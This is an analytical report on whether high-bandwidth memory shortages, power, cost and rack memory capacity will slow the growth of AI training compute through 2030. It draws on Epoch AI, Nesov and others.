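Power limits how many accelerators data centres can run, and affects production only indirectly, when customers without enough electricity postpone their orders. In November 2025, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, whether power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing would be the biggest constraint. According to a summary by VectorShift, Huang answered that all four were constraints and all could be solved. Nine months later, Kress singled out memory prices and described a forecast limited by supply. If a lack of power were already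 holding back orders, NVIDIA would be more likely to have trouble selling its GPUs than making them. Some customers may be buying GPUs before they have the electricity to run them, though, so strong sales don't show that power is plentiful.

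## What does the memory wall mean for the pace of compute scaling?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If HBM supply is the limiting factor, the accelerators built in 2027 will have only about 2.3 times the combined speed of those built in 2026. Training runs can still grow faster than chip production until about 2029, because the largest known run probably used only about 2% of the world's AI chips.

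### The factors behind training compute

The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilization × duration

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 41% utilization. Epoch AI reports that training took 72 days. Multiplying these numbers gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁵ usually quoted for the model.

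Each memory limit acts mainly on one of the four factors:

| Limit | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HBM output | accelerators | manufacturers can complete fewer packages |
| Size of dies and packages | peak FLOP/s | each accelerator has room for fewer arithmetic units |
| HBM capacity per accelerator | utilization | developers have to split models more finely, which adds communication |
| HBM and network bandwidth | utilization | arithmetic units wait for data |
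| Latency | utilization | extra accelerators eventually stop shortening a training step |
| HBM faults | duration | restarts use up part of the available time |

The utilization and duration of training runs can't grow for long. Published runs reach about 20 to 55% of peak speed, so perfect memory and networks would give them a one-time increase in compute of about two to five times. Runs longer than a year are unlikely. Sustained growth therefore has to come from more accelerators or faster ones. Data movement is expected to reduce utilization at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s, about 20 times the compute of the largest known run. For the next year or two, the supply of HBM matters more than this limit.

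### A scenario for 2027

TrendForce expects HBM output to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027. If it grows by 55% and the average accelerator carries as much memory as before, manufacturers can build 55% more accelerators. The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs has grown by a factor of 1.47 a year since 2017. If that trend continues, the accelerators built in 2027 would have about 2.3 times the combined computing speed of those built in 2026 (1.55 × 1.47).

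The result depends heavily on how much memory goes into each accelerator:

| HBM per accelerator | Growth in accelerators built | Growth in their total 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 1.38-fold, the average since 2017 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Stays the same | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| Falls by a third | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Cutting memory by a third brings growth closest to the historical rate of frontier runs, but designers can do this only once or twice before models become hard to fit. It would also take 2.3 times as many processor dies and packages. Growth in HBM output will also slow, because once producers can't move any more wafers from other memory, HBM can grow only as fast as DRAM as a whole. If HBM output grew at the 24% that TrendForce forecasts for all DRAM in 2027, computing speed would grow 1.8-fold a year.

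These figures describe one year's production. The installed stock, which includes older chips, would at first grow slightly faster than production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, and projects similar growth in 2026, which would add 40 million. If output then rose 2.3-fold in 2027, it would add about 91 million more and make the stock 2.5 times as large as a year earlier.

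Spending trends lead to a similar estimate. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI suggests two- to threefold.

Higher HBM prices reduce this only a little if NVIDIA passes on no more than the extra cost. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) puts a complete Blackwell system at about $55,000 per GPU, including networking and buildings. At the average prices forecast for 2027, the HBM for a 288 GB GPU would cost about $4,700 more than in 2026, or 9% of the system's cost per GPU. The increase would be several times as large if NVIDIA raised its prices to keep the same percentage margin.

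Training compute for frontier runs grows four- to fivefold a year, about twice the growth factor in this scenario. Longer runs can cover part of the gap. Epoch AI found that the length of notable training runs has grown about 1.2-fold a year since 2010, and it separately estimated about 1.4-fold for frontier runs. The rest has to come from giving each run a larger share of the world's chips.

### What forecasts assume about memory

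In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
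| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as the current limits on chip production, but expected planned expansion to provide about 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run. It expected power to run short first and chips second. Latency is a looser limit than either.

The forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by the end of 2030 still looks reachable, and memory would probably not prevent it. Getting there from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes growth of about 3.5-fold a year, less than the historical rate. If chip output grows 2.3-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold a year after that, the world will have about 1.2 billion H100 equivalents by the end of 2030. A three-month run of that size at 40% utilization would need about 64 million of them, or 5% of the total.

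The growth in that calculation would run out of electricity before HBM, even though HBM is the scarcer input now. Epoch AI counted 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, and expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030. At that efficiency, 1.2 billion H100 equivalents would draw about 500 GW, slightly more than the average output of all US power stations in 2023.

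Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also expects the trend to hold. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Memory is not a main topic of the report, which mentions chips only as one of several possible supply bottlenecks. It expects installed computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, the same rate as in the HBM scenario, and says this leaves room for frontier runs because each uses only about 2.5% of the total.

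That room would shrink quickly. If capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, it will be 64 times larger in five years. A run with 1,000 times the compute would then occupy 39% of the world's capacity if it lasted as long as today's runs. If it lasted four times as long, it would occupy about 10%, which is more plausible but still a large share for one company's training run.

A more cautious Epoch AI essay forecasts that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once, while a large data centre takes one to three years and an advanced chip factory four to five. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see results before committing more money must therefore wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster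 would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

The essay does not count memory plants among the constraints, but they fit its argument because new ones take more than three years to build. But spending hasn't slowed so far. The essay put OpenAI's compute growth at 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure.

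Nesov expects compute growth to slow after about 2028 because of its cost. He estimates that the largest training systems became 160 times as fast between 2022 and 2026, a 3.55-fold increase each year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

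This argument counts memory only as part of a chip's price. A commenter replying to Nesov on the same page instead splits growth into physical factors. Over the next three years, the commenter expects the speed of each square millimetre of chip to rise 1.35-fold a year, the area of AI chips produced 1.65-fold, and the share used in one training run 1.5-fold, which multiply to about 3.3-fold a year. The commenter points out that AI chips use only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so production can rise as fast as packaging and memory allow. The expected 1.65-fold growth in chip area is slightly higher than TrendForce's forecast for HBM.

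The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, used similar numbers. In the forecast, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and the leading companies take larger shares of it.

The reply forecasts growth of about 1.56-fold a year once the spare factory capacity is used up and shares stop rising. Nesov's figure of 1.4 is too low, according to the reply, partly because chip designers would have to accept smaller profits in a slower market. Nesov answered that removing those profits would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years.

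### How rack memory limits model size

Nesov also argues that the HBM in a scale-up domain limits the size of models worth training, because a company has to run the finished model for many users at a reasonable speed. To generate one token for each user, the GPUs have to read nearly all of the weights and every user's key-value cache. If the model is too big for one rack, developers can split its layers across successive racks, but every token then has to pass through every rack.

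Suppose weights fill half of each rack's HBM and caches fill the other half, and let *R* be the time needed to read all of it. A token waits *R*/2 in each rack for the weights. With *N* racks in a row, the users form *N* groups that take turns, so each rack reads only a fraction 1/*N* of its caches at a time. Over the whole chain, the caches therefore add *R*/2 just once:

time for one pass = (*N* + 1) × *R* ÷ 2

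A service that gives each user 80 tokens a second can allow 37.5 milliseconds per pass if each pass yields three tokens. This is possible when a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The table shows the largest model that meets this target with weights stored in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, ignoring delays in the network between domains:

| Scale-up domain | HBM (TB) | Time to read it (ms) | Domains in a row | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
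|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 24 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 72 GPUs in GB200 | 13.4 | 23 | 2 | 24 |
| 72 GPUs in GB300 | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 18 |
| 72 Rubins | 20.7 | 15 | 4 | 74 |
| 144 Rubin Ultras, original design | 147 | 32 | 1 | 131 |
| 72 Rubin Ultras, 192 GB of HBM4E each | 13.8 | 6 | 11 | 135 |
| 72 Rubin Ultras, 192 GB of improved HBM4 each | 13.8 | 8 | 8 | 98 |

The row for the original Rubin Ultra uses the rack bandwidth of 4.6 petabytes per second from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. The last two rows assume that NVIDIA sells the smaller version in racks of 72, and use the midpoint of TrendForce's speed range for each memory type.

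Moving from eight-GPU servers to racks raised the limit on the size of model that can be served about twentyfold. GB300 has more memory than GB200 but a lower limit, because its HBM is no faster and so takes longer to read in full. Rubin has the same memory capacity as GB300 but can serve a model four times as large.

For the same reason, the reported cut in Rubin Ultra's memory hardly lowers the limit. Shorter stacks hold less but keep their bandwidth, so each rack finishes sooner and a token can visit more racks in the same time. In a long chain, capacity almost drops out of the calculation:

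largest model ≈ time for one pass × bandwidth of one rack ÷ bytes per parameter

A change from HBM4E to HBM4 would therefore do more harm than losing four layers per stack. The cut still makes the smallest installation that can run such a model much larger, because eleven racks of the smaller GPUs contain 1,584 processor dies, compared with 576 in the single rack of the original design. Each extra rack also adds a network delay and more parts that can fail.

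This limit applies to running a model, whether to serve customers or to generate text during reinforcement learning. Pretraining has no deadline for each token, so developers can spread the weights over many more racks. But few companies would spend billions of dollars training a model they could only run slowly.

The corresponding amount of training compute depends on how sparse the model is. Nesov estimates that a model using one in 32 of its parameters should train on about 240 tokens for each parameter in use, and a model using one in eight on about 120. With 74 trillion parameters, the limit for Rubin, the sparser model would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 8 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the denser one 6 × 10²⁸, 65 times Astra's compute. On GB300 racks, the same calculation gives 5 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a very sparse model could already reach the limit on today's hardware.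 Developers can respond by using more of the parameters for each token, which raises the useful amount of training compute without needing more memory for the weights.

Training text might run out before rack memory does. The sparser model on Rubin would need 555 trillion tokens, while Nesov puts the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion before any filtering. The largest training sets disclosed by early 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. In small experiments, training on the same text five times works almost as well as using new text, but five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide only 200 trillion.

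### Taking a larger share of the chips

A shortage of HBM limits the industry's growth, but a single company can grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the chips then in operation. Its compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, these three developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. These estimates are rough, and the world total depends on how quickly data centres install the chips they buy.

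A single training run is smaller still. At 40% utilization, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 300,000 H100 equivalents for three months. That number is less than a fifth of the H100 equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and about 2% of the 16 million then operating worldwide.

If one company obtained 30% of the world's compute and used half of it for one run, that run would have 15% of the total, about eight times the present share. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the industry 2.3-fold, runs would reach that share in about three years, which is the basis for the estimate of 2029. Extending runs to a year would allow another fourfold increase in compute, enough for about two more years of growth at these rates. The 30% is only an assumption, and customer use will compete with training for the same chips.

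Companies can shift compute between them without any new memory. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That alone is about as much computing power as is estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Such demand raises rental prices, and Epoch AI reported in May that an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more than at the start of 2026.

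In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If HBM limits growth in the world total to 2.3-fold a year, both periods halve. The two companies would then reach about 80% in two and a half years, after which they could grow little faster than the industry.

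Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth in compute from that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, compute would still grow, but more slowly.

### More capability from each FLOP

Better data and algorithms also let developers build a stronger model from the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Combined with hardware growth of 2.3-fold a year, this would increase effective compute more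 than fourfold a year, even if a company's share of chips stayed the same. However, the largest known run used almost 100 million times as much compute as these experiments, so the gains at the frontier could be quite different.

OpenAI released evidence from much larger models in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in a text it had not seen.

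On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began to produce major results in mathematics had about 0.76. These losses correspond to probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the typical correct token.

Most of the improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later.

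This shows that pretraining improved in 2026 despite the memory shortage, but it is weak evidence about whether compute is growing faster. As Raschka points out, OpenAI did not plot the loss against training FLOP, so the fall could come from larger runs, better data or better algorithms. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up. The measurements also rely on a small test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports concerns that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the results.

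Pretraining loss also does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The reverse also seems to happen, since Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a sharp change in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two capability indexes. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

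Algorithmic progress may slow down if compute growth does. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. The measured benefit of such a method rises as runs grow, but stays small if compute stands still. He thinks the effect is modest when companies measure their progress every few months, because compute changes little in that time.

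Companies also need compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. In another reply to Nesov, a commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would slow to half its present rate in two or three years.
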